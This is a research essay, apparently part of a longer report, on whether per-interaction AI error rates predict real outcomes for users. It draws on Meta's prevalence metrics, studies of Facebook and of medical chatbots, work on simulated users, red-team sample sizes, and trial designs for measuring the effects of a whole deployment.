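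Meta could also point to an outside assessment by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021. It concluded that, in all material respects, Meta had effective controls and had calculated its metrics according to its stated methods. The firm explicitly excluded Meta's rules and the labelling of content from its opinion. The assessment is good evidence that Meta did not invent or miscalculate its numbers, but it doesn't address the complaint that an accurately calculated number gave parents a false impression.

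Bejar proposed requiring companies to publish data on users' experiences alongside their financial results. For example, a company would publish the percentage of teenagers who received unwanted sexual advances each quarter. This figure would still be subjective and could mislead, but it would show the share of teenagers affected and include advances that nobody reported.

### What the court cases decided

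In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, with a penalty of $375 million. The verdict concerned Meta's conduct and public statements about safety more broadly, and did not establish that the company had miscalculated prevalence.

Four of the larger group of states went to trial against Meta in California in August, but Meta settled with the whole group less than ten days later. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and resolves their claim that Meta intentionally misled the public about safety, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026). *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. No court decided whether its prevalence reports were misleading.

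The amount Meta will pay under the agreement is also uncertain. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts it at about $18 billion over ten years, while PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* cites New Jersey's attorney general for a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion. Part of the money depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt similar restrictions and make payments of their own.

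The settlement adds some new reporting. An independent auditor will check that Meta keeps to the terms. The auditor will have access to company data and staff, report to a committee of state attorneys general and publish summaries of its findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use in $18B* (2026). Scientific American reports that the settlement will also set up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. Meta says it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences, which sounds close to what Bejar wanted, but its summary of the terms doesn't include a duty to publish the results or any change to prevalence.

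The best-known term of the settlement could reduce the amount of bullying teenagers see without affecting its prevalence. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. A teenager who used to spend four hours a day there will see roughly half as many posts and therefore half as much bullying, but the *share* of views that are of bullying need not change. If the teenager spends the other two hours on TikTok, the total amount of bullying they see may not fall either. Meta itself says that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another, and measurements confined to Facebook and Instagram would not include what they see there.

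New Mexico has also pursued a later case against Meta over privacy and moderation. Its claims, like those in the states' complaint, are allegations, so they can't show whether prevalence was a fair measure.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Prevalence figures and surveys of bad experiences can't show whether people would have been better off without social media. Someone who encountered bullying on Instagram might otherwise have encountered it at school, or might have found friends on Instagram who more than made up for it. To find out, researchers need to compare people who have social media with similar people who don't.

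Facebook's early history offers such a comparison. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread from college to college over the next two years or so. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). They took a national survey in which American students regularly answered questions about their mental health, and compared how the answers changed at colleges that had just got Facebook with how they changed at colleges still waiting for it:

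effect = change at colleges with Facebook − change at colleges without it

As a hypothetical example, if the share of students with symptoms of depression rose from 20% to 24% at the first group of colleges and from 20% to 22% at the second, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. Facebook generally came to more selective colleges first, but a constant difference between colleges does not affect the estimate. As with the Stack Overflow comparison, the method fails only if the two groups would have followed different trends even without Facebook.

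Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimated at about 22% of the effect of losing a job. By Geoffrey Rose's reasoning about small shifts in a whole population, if every student's mental health worsened by that much, the share of students with serious cases would rise by nearly a fifth, from 5% to about 5.9%. More students also reported that poor mental health was affecting their academic work.

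The researchers' evidence on causes points to unfavourable comparisons with other people. Students who saw their classmates' parties and friendships may have concluded that everyone else was having a better time. BEEF covered this same harm, which comes from posts that break no rule. If Facebook had published its prevalence figure in 2005, when its users were mostly students posting under their real names, the figure would probably have been very low, and it would not have reflected this effect.

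The estimate is for whole colleges, so it includes any effect on students who never joined. For example, a student without an account might have missed invitations once everybody else organised parties online. Most studies of individual users would leave that out. (Researchers could study an AI product that reaches some places before others in much the same way.)

It's harder to say how much the result applies to social media now. Facebook in 2005 had no personalised feed of recommended videos and no phone app, and students mostly saw people they knew on it. Later services may be worse for young people because they take up far more time, or better because they offer more to enjoy. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm its users without showing them much forbidden content, but its figure of 0.085 is not an estimate of Instagram's effect on teenagers in 2026.

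### Users who would prefer that nobody had the app

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's decision to keep using an app shows that it benefits them. In experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, they first asked how much students would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others at their college kept using it. Users wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, so both apps were valuable by this standard measure.

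The researchers then asked about everyone at the college giving up the app together, including the student. On average users would now *pay* for this to happen, $28 in the case of TikTok and $10 in the case of Instagram. The two sets of answers fit together if a world where nobody at the college has the app counts as zero:

| Situation | Average value to a TikTok user | Average value to an Instagram user |
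|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the college uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everyone uses it except the student | −$87 (computed) | −$57 (computed) |

A student acting alone can choose only between the last two rows, and does better by staying. Students would be better off on average in the first row, but none of them can get there alone. Students without an account would also pay for the others to stop, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, so the apps were making non-users worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the apps existed.

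These are students' predictions about a situation that few if any of them had experienced, and they might enjoy four weeks without TikTok but not four years. The dollar amounts are probably less reliable than the change of sign. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat heavy use, or high satisfaction with each video, as proof that a product improves people's lives, because each student could enjoy most of what they watched and still prefer that nobody at the college had the app.

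### Experiments around the 2020 election

The evidence of political harm is much weaker. Before the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran several large experiments on volunteers. One of them, by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. It paid randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote and compared them with users who deactivated for only one week. The effects on polarisation (including how much people disliked the other party), on turnout and on whether people thought the election legitimate were all close to zero and precisely estimated.

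Other experiments changed what people saw. In a study of 23,377 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan, Jaime Settle and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources in some participants' feeds by about a third and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranked feed with the newest posts first for three months. People then saw more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language, but again their polarisation didn't detectably change. There was no sign that the newest-first feed did more damage to people's attitudes, although its larger share of untrustworthy content would have suggested that it did.

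So a measure of content can indicate harm where there is none, as well as miss real harm. However, Facebook took emergency steps against misinformation around the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that these steps temporarily changed the ranked feed, which may have made it look better in the comparison than it usually was.

In a later analysis of the deactivation experiment, Allcott and colleagues (2025) found that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect is not far below the 0.085 effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges. The college figure might be expected to be larger because it includes the effect of classmates' use on a student, but the users, period and product also differed.

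The election experiments can't measure the effect of everyone having Facebook. A person who logged off for six weeks still had friends and relatives who used it, and still heard from politicians and journalists who wrote with it in mind. Any polarisation that spreads this way would affect both groups, so comparing them would miss it, just as an ordinary drug trial misses antibiotic resistance. Six weeks may also be too short to undo the effects of ten years of use.

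Other evidence, however, suggests that social media did not have a large effect on polarisation. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation in the United States had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media, such as people over 75. Social media is therefore unlikely to be the main cause unless it reached those people indirectly, for example through television programmes that had begun covering what was popular online.

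## Can a per-interaction rate predict what happens to users?

When an outcome takes too long to measure, doctors often measure something quicker in its place, called a surrogate endpoint. For example, a trial can show within weeks whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but it would take years to show whether the drug prevents strokes. People use per-interaction rates the same way when they take a low hallucination rate as a sign that a model will be good for its users.

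### What makes a surrogate valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed conditions for a valid surrogate. According to *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, the treatment has to improve both the surrogate and the real outcome, and the two have to be correlated. It is much harder to meet the remaining condition, that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate:

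P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The vertical bar means "given". Once a doctor knows a patient's blood pressure, learning which drug the patient took should not change the estimated risk of a stroke. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard "very high, and probably unrealistic".

A trial reported in the same year showed that a plausible surrogate can fail badly. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, but nobody knew whether they also prevented deaths. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested this. Of 2,309 patients who tried one of three drugs, 1,727 responded with fewer extra beats. The researchers randomly assigned only those patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. Over an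 average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo (3.0%).

The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug, as measured by the surrogate.

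CAST's result has limits too. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied it to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied. Researchers therefore need to check a surrogate separately for different treatments and groups of patients.

With AI, the treatment is the model that people use, and the surrogate is its rate. Because the rate measures a model rather than a person, researchers have to give different models to different groups and see whether the groups with better-scoring models do better. Prentice's hardest condition would require two products with the same rate to be equally good for their users. The AI tutors in the Turkish trial fail this condition if the rate comes from testing the underlying model, since both ran on GPT-4 but only one lowered test scores. A more realistic standard would require differences in rates to regularly predict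 differences in outcomes. Blood pressure roughly meets that standard, because many drugs that lower it in different ways also prevent strokes.

### People using chatbots for medical decisions

Medical advice is a good place to look for a link between per-interaction rates and what happens to users, because many people already ask chatbots for it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll which found that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

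Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. Doctors had already decided on the correct answers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

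When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, which worked without the models, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one compared with the people who used them. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

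The transcripts show where the accuracy disappeared:

| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models did worse in conversation partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also responded inconsistently. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

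Users then dropped many of the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

Averaged over the three models, the loss works out roughly as

0.949 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

where 0.72 is the share of the models' accuracy that survived the conversation, and 0.50 is the most that then reached the users' answers. A test of the model alone measures only the 0.949. A judge reading transcripts could also estimate the 0.72, but finding the last factor requires asking users what they concluded.

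Exam scores did not predict users' results any better. The models answered 236 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and sometimes scored above 80% on a topic where their users scored below 20%.

Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, doubts that people pretending to be ill behave like real patients, who care much more about the answer and may already know something about the problem. This is a stronger objection to the 34.5% figure than to the comparison between groups, because the control group was pretending too. But pretending may have handicapped the chatbot users more, because they had only a written scenario to work from, while a real patient can tell a model exactly where it hurts. Reiter cites a trial in which 100 real patients used a Google medical chatbot before an appointment, with doctors monitoring. The doctors stopped none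 of the sessions, though they added safety information or corrected minor errors in three. By the rule of three, the absence of stopped sessions is still compatible with up to 3% of sessions being bad enough to stop.

The models in the Oxford study also date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher when tested alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

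### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow, so testers often use a second model to simulate the user. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. Their scores for naming conditions in each scenario were unrelated to those of real participants, and their scores for choosing a course of action were only weakly related.

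Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found similar problems in customer service. They had 451 people work through 165 tasks, such as booking a flight, and compared them with 31 models playing the same customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and rarely objected when the AI agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

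A tester can't correct for the error that simulated users introduce by subtracting a fixed amount. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that simulated users made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. The simulated users also represented some groups of people less accurately than others, including speakers of Indian English.

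Models that judge conversations can be biased towards rating them as good. In *UXBench* (2026), the most accurate of 26 models recognised 89.1% of the interactions that users had rated good but only 61.5% of those they had rated bad. A failure rate based on such a model's judgements could leave out many of the conversations that users found unsatisfactory.

Simulations can improve if developers train them on human behaviour, but this requires running a study with people first. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, trained a simulator on real conversations, which raised the correlation between its accuracy and real users' accuracy on new questions by 0.22 to 0.26.

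### Do people do better with better models?

Chang and colleagues also compared the accuracy of two models alone with the accuracy of people using them, on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. When people used the models, GPT-4o still led, but only by 5 to 9 points, so its advantage was about three to five times larger in the test without users. People sometimes caught the weaker model's mistakes, and they described the questions less clearly than a test does.

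On individual questions, a model's accuracy was a poorer guide to its users' accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if the two had differed only by chance.

A test can also predict one outcome but not another. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do short professional tasks with one of 13 models or with no AI. Each year of model progress cut the time people took by about 8%. On analysis and writing tasks, models trained with more computing power produced better work on their own, and the best scored above 6 out of 7. But people using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. Those with the strongest models handed in worse work than the model could have done alone, even though a grade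 of 5 or more doubled their pay.

An employer who chose whichever of these models did the best work on its own might therefore have got work that was faster but no better. Merali's participants had only a plain chat window, so the result may not hold for newer systems that can carry out a whole task.

Two studies of biology novices suggest that a model's test scores predict users' results better when the test resembles the users' work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, often close to or above that of the models alone, so the models' scores were a good guide to theirs. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a physical laboratory for eight weeks. The models did well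 on biology tests, but 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Only nine people completed the tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and novices with AI tended to get further through the steps.

Only some of these results count against the rates. All of them concern what individuals achieved in minutes or weeks, and detecting slower effects, such as a loss of skill, requires longer trials.

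### When the rates are good evidence

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that one can calculate which claims a safety test supports. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either 1% of the time or half as often, and a test of 520 prompts produces none. The ratio of the chances of this result at the two rates is

(0.99 / 0.995)^520 ≈ 0.07

so the clean test shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 towards the lower rate. That is strong evidence. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same clean test is hardly any evidence at all. A tenfold shift in the odds takes 458 prompts in the first case and 4,602 in the second.

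The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt. If the prompts come in families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give only as much information as about 274 independent ones.

A single failure can be enough evidence to act on if it is very harmful. The person with symptoms of a bleed around the brain could have died by following the advice to lie down, so a developer doesn't need to study the whole deployment to decide that such an answer is worth fixing. One confirmed failure is also far better evidence of what a model is able to do than a test that finds no failures. If a tester's procedure would produce a false alarm only 1% of the time, a confirmed failure can shift the odds a hundredfold towards the model being capable of it. But a single failure is enough to act on only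 if the harm would follow fairly directly from the answer. A model can answer dangerous questions well without enabling a novice to do the work, as the laboratory trial showed.

A per-interaction rate can help predict total harm when each error harms a separate person. *CARE-Bench* cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were and 64.8% of cases suitable for home care as more urgent than they were. Missed emergencies harm separate people, so a health service could reasonably multiply the 51.6% rate by the number of similar cases, allowing for how many people follow the advice. The harm from needless hospital visits is harder to add up, because each visit lengthens the queue for everybody and its effect depends on how full the hospital already is.

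Yu and colleagues assign a typical cost to each failure in their risk estimates and add these up to get an annual liability of around $10,000 for a medium-sized platform. This estimate is rough, but a company could use it to decide how much to spend on prevention.

Tests predict a model's rate of misbehaviour better when the sample resembles real use. When Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 comparisons (on a logarithmic scale). Older conversations gave worse predictions. Estimates from a public collection made in 2023 and 2024 were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. These predictions cover only the model's behaviour and leave out what users do with the answers.

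Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble those that real attackers write, but finding no failures on them puts no upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

The form of the questions also affects the results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer models on cases written in everyday language. The models chose an appropriate level of care 84.4% of the time when they had to pick a lettered option and 78.7% when they answered freely. Free answers were right for 84.7% of cases that included objective data but only 72.6% of those with symptoms alone, which is often all a person at home has. The same paper points out that ChatGPT Health's 51.6% pools many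 variants of each case. The basic versions included only four emergencies, far too few to give a reliable rate, and the service underrated one of them.

Many errors cancel when we compare a new version of a model with the last one. If a judge misses half the failures of both versions, each measured rate is half the true one, but their ratio is correct. The unknown chance that a failure hurts somebody cancels too, as long as people use both versions in the same way. Even with the old public conversations, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two OpenAI models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

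But comparing versions requires a large sample. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the chance is only 23%. Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more during the life of one version than between successive versions, partly because OpenAI adjusted its systems during that time. A small difference between two versions may therefore mean very little.

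### Is a rate useless if it can't forecast outcomes?

Testing models alone is still useful because the resulting rate can help explain an outcome that it failed to predict. In the Oxford study, Bean and colleagues would have had trouble locating the problem without the models' 94.9% score when tested alone. Because the models could already identify the conditions, better questions and clearer suggestions would probably have helped more than additional medical knowledge. If the models had scored 40% alone, the same poor results with users would have needed different fixes.

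A bad rate is also more informative than a good one. A medical model that names a relevant condition in 10% of cases will probably help few people, but one that does so in 95% may or may not help. The biology novices sometimes did better than the models they used, so a low score doesn't guarantee poor results with users. It is still a good enough reason to reject a model before an expensive trial with people, much as drug companies reject compounds in the laboratory.

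Kaur draws a similar lesson from medicine, where the failure of small early trials to reveal harms led regulators to demand better trials rather than abandon them. The objection does succeed against a developer who publishes only a rate and invites readers to infer that users will benefit. How much they can infer depends on the following conditions:

| | A rate is good evidence when | A rate is weak evidence when |
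|---|---|---|
| Severity | One failure could do great harm directly | The harm depends on many further steps |
| Adding up | Each failure harms different people | Failures make each other worse |
| Sample | The prompts come from recent real use | Testers chose the prompts for their difficulty |
| Comparison | A new version replaces an old one and people use it in the same way | People start using AI where they had none |
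| User's part | The user only has to pass on the answer | The user has to supply facts and choose among suggestions |

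## How can the effects of a whole deployment be measured?

Researchers can get better evidence of AI's effects than per-interaction rates. Some effects on a school system or a labour market are too diffuse to measure, but fewer than one might think. Economists and medical researchers have several ways to study something that reaches many people at once, and they have already tried most of them on AI. Whether these methods work depends mainly on whether researchers can still find a comparison group without the AI, or with less of it.

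### Trials of individual people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

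The March 2025 version of the paper reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But voice users generally spent more time with it, 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, so the assignment partly determined how long people used it. Adjusting for time compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which undoes much of the benefit of assigning people at random. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse results, whichever condition they were in.

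The trial didn't randomise how much people used ChatGPT, so this last finding is only a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who felt lonelier that month may have used it more. The trial also can't show whether chatbots are good or bad for people in general, because every participant was given one. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

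*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that came closer to having a group without a chatbot. In it, 2,028 British adults talked to a model every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 talked to it once and answered a final survey a month later. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Users of the warm versions were nevertheless sadder when conversations ended, and four weeks of daily conversations had no discernible benefit for people's psychological and social health. A developer relying on ratings of first conversations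 would have overestimated how much people would like the warm versions in the long run.

The people who had a single session were not new to AI. A third of the main group had used it for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and the comparison group came from the same pool. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial of the companion chatbot Replika in which the control group did an activity without AI, but that trial also controlled only what people did as part of it.

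Companies also have little reason to keep a control group once they like a product. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes how Alibaba tested an AI agent with 647 customer service workers from 15 to 31 August 2024, over 680,676 chats. The next day it gave the agent to all its workers. The trial could measure what changed within 17 days, but no control group remained for checking whether workers lost skill over the following year.

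### Why A/B tests miss spillovers

Developers routinely run short trials such as A/B tests, in which they give a new version of a product to a random share of users and compare those users with the rest. The comparison assumes that one person's version doesn't affect anyone else.

Suppose 10,000 people in a city apply for jobs, employers hold 1,000 interviews, and a company gives half of the applicants a tool that writes better applications. The results might look like this:

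| Who has the tool | Users who get an interview | Non-users who get an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10% |
| Half of the applicants | 12% | 8% |
| Everyone | 10% | – |

Giving the tool to everyone would not increase the number of interviews, because that number is fixed, yet the A/B test shows a gain of four percentage points (12% versus 8%). Spillovers can also hide a benefit. If users teach friends in the comparison group what they have learned from a tool, those friends improve too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

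Researchers can measure such spillovers by randomising twice. In a French trial of help for young job seekers, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) first randomly decided what share of job seekers in each of 235 areas would be offered help, from none to all. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each area would get the offer. When they compared those who weren't offered help in areas where many others were with job seekers in areas where nobody was, they found that the programme's gains came partly at the expense of those left out. An AI company could use the same design, with cities as the areas.

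### Randomising whole schools and firms

Another solution is to randomise whole classes, schools or firms, so that most spillovers stay within a group. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026), a study plan, argues for this design because pupils might otherwise share the AI's help with classmates in the control group.

The disadvantage is that the sample becomes less informative. Pupils at the same school resemble each other, so the hundredth pupil from a school adds less information than the first. If m pupils from each school take part, and r is the correlation between two pupils at the same school, then

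effective sample = number of pupils / [1 + (m − 1)r]

where the denominator is the same factor that increased the variance when hospitals shared a model. With 10,000 pupils in 100 schools and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the trial carries the information of about 1,700 independent pupils. Testing ten times as many pupils in the same schools would raise this only to about 1,960, and no number of extra pupils could raise it above 2,000. Spreading the original 10,000 pupils over 200 schools would raise it to about 2,900.

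If half of the 100 schools get the AI, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations. It would probably miss an effect of 0.085, the estimated effect of Facebook's arrival at American colleges. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that small would require about 260 schools, or fewer if the researchers adjusted for pupils' earlier results. Such a trial would be expensive, but a large developer or a government could afford it.

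In its Sierra Leone trial, Google had to choose between a more precise estimate and a lower risk of spillovers. It randomised classes instead of whole schools, which gave it 48 groups instead of 12, but many teachers then taught both Gemini and control classes. Monitors recorded only two cases of a control pupil sitting in on a Gemini lesson. Google argues that any spillover would make the measured benefit too small. That is right if control pupils picked up some of the benefit, but not if teachers neglected their control classes to prepare the Gemini lessons.

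In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomised 53 year groups in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Pupils in the chosen groups practised mathematics on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their remedial lessons. Assignment to the programme raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The trial did not isolate the tutor's effect, because no group used the website alone. Other studies have found similar gains from Khan Academy without the AI, so the tutor may have added little or nothing.

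Trials can also randomise firms. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a trial with 515 startups, randomly chosen firms learned how others had reorganised their work around AI. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other firms, and they were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, but their demand for labour did not change. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard explains that all 515 firms had access to leading models and technical training, so the trial measures the value of advice about using AI, not of AI itself. If some of the new customers came from competitors, the whole economy gained less than these firms did. A trial in Kenya, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead randomised access to an AI business assistant and found no clear average effect on revenues and profits.

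### Staggered rollouts

Few companies will let a researcher decide at random whether they get a new tool. If the tool reaches some of them earlier than others, for reasons unrelated to their prospects, the later ones can serve as a control group. Suppose one group of firms gets an AI coding assistant this year and another gets it next year, and that they hire these numbers of programmers per firm:

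| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that got the assistant this year | 50 | 41 | −9 |
| Firms still waiting for it | 40 | 36 | −4 |

Firms with the assistant hire more programmers than firms without it, which makes AI look good for jobs. But they also hire nine fewer than they did last year, which makes it look very bad. Neither comparison is fair, because the first group was hiring more to begin with, and hiring fell at both. Researchers can solve both problems as they did for Facebook's arrival at colleges, by subtracting the change at the firms still waiting (a method called difference-in-differences):

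effect = (41 − 50) − (36 − 40) = −5

As before, this assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, applied this method to 5,414 firms that stored their code on GitHub. A simple comparison between adopters and non-adopters of GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, gave contradictory results. Adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to the other firms, while the adopters' technical workforce grew by 6.7%. Both results occurred because adopters had hired unusually fast in 2021, before Copilot was available to large companies.

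The researchers instead used the dates of contract reviews that the firms had scheduled with GitHub before Copilot launched for large companies in January 2023. Buying new software is easier during such a review because the lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff are already meeting. A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. The reviews led only about one firm in five to adopt Copilot, so the effect on those firms must have been several times as large. Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly technical hiring at those firms fell by 29%, and hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40%. Hiring of experienced software engineers did not fall, and firms did not dismiss more people.

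Ordinary budget cycles are an unlikely explanation, because reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff. The people affected include graduates whom these firms would otherwise have hired, and who may never have used Copilot at work.

These are effects on firms, and effects on the economy could be smaller or larger. Raymond and Dillon note that the graduates may find jobs elsewhere, but also that adopters may take business from competitors, who then hire fewer people. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that startups whose work was more exposed to AI cut jobs after ChatGPT's release, but new firms offset the loss in total employment. The people who lost their jobs still spent longer unemployed and moved to lower-paid work.

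Firms that are waiting to adopt an AI tool eventually adopt it. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms in the GitHub study had adopted Copilot, and rival assistants were about to launch versions for large companies.

### Outages, surveys and usage records

Researchers can sometimes study a tool's effects when it suddenly becomes unavailable. After an order from Italy's data protection authority, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country from 31 March to 28 April 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. More people also began using tools that bypass such blocks.

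A ban or an outage shows how much people depend on a tool at that moment, but not how they would have worked if they had never had it, because they may have lost skills or abandoned older methods while using it. Output could fall sharply either because the tool is very useful or because relying on it has made people less able to work without it.

Surveys can cover outcomes that servers don't record, such as pay or loneliness. Users and non-users differ in many ways, so it helps to question the same people repeatedly and compare how they change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked two rounds of surveys, covering 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, to official employment records. They found that chatbots' average effects on pay and hours were close to zero. This is compatible with the fall in hiring at GitHub's customers. The Danish results mostly describe people who already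 had jobs, and those companies' technical headcount did not detectably change in the first year either.

To detect effects that reach both users and non-users, researchers also have to track outcomes in each group, not only the difference between the groups.

Researchers can learn little about outcomes from usage records until they link them to other data. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions alongside the four-week trial. According to the MIT Media Lab, the study also compared users' survey answers with features of their conversations.

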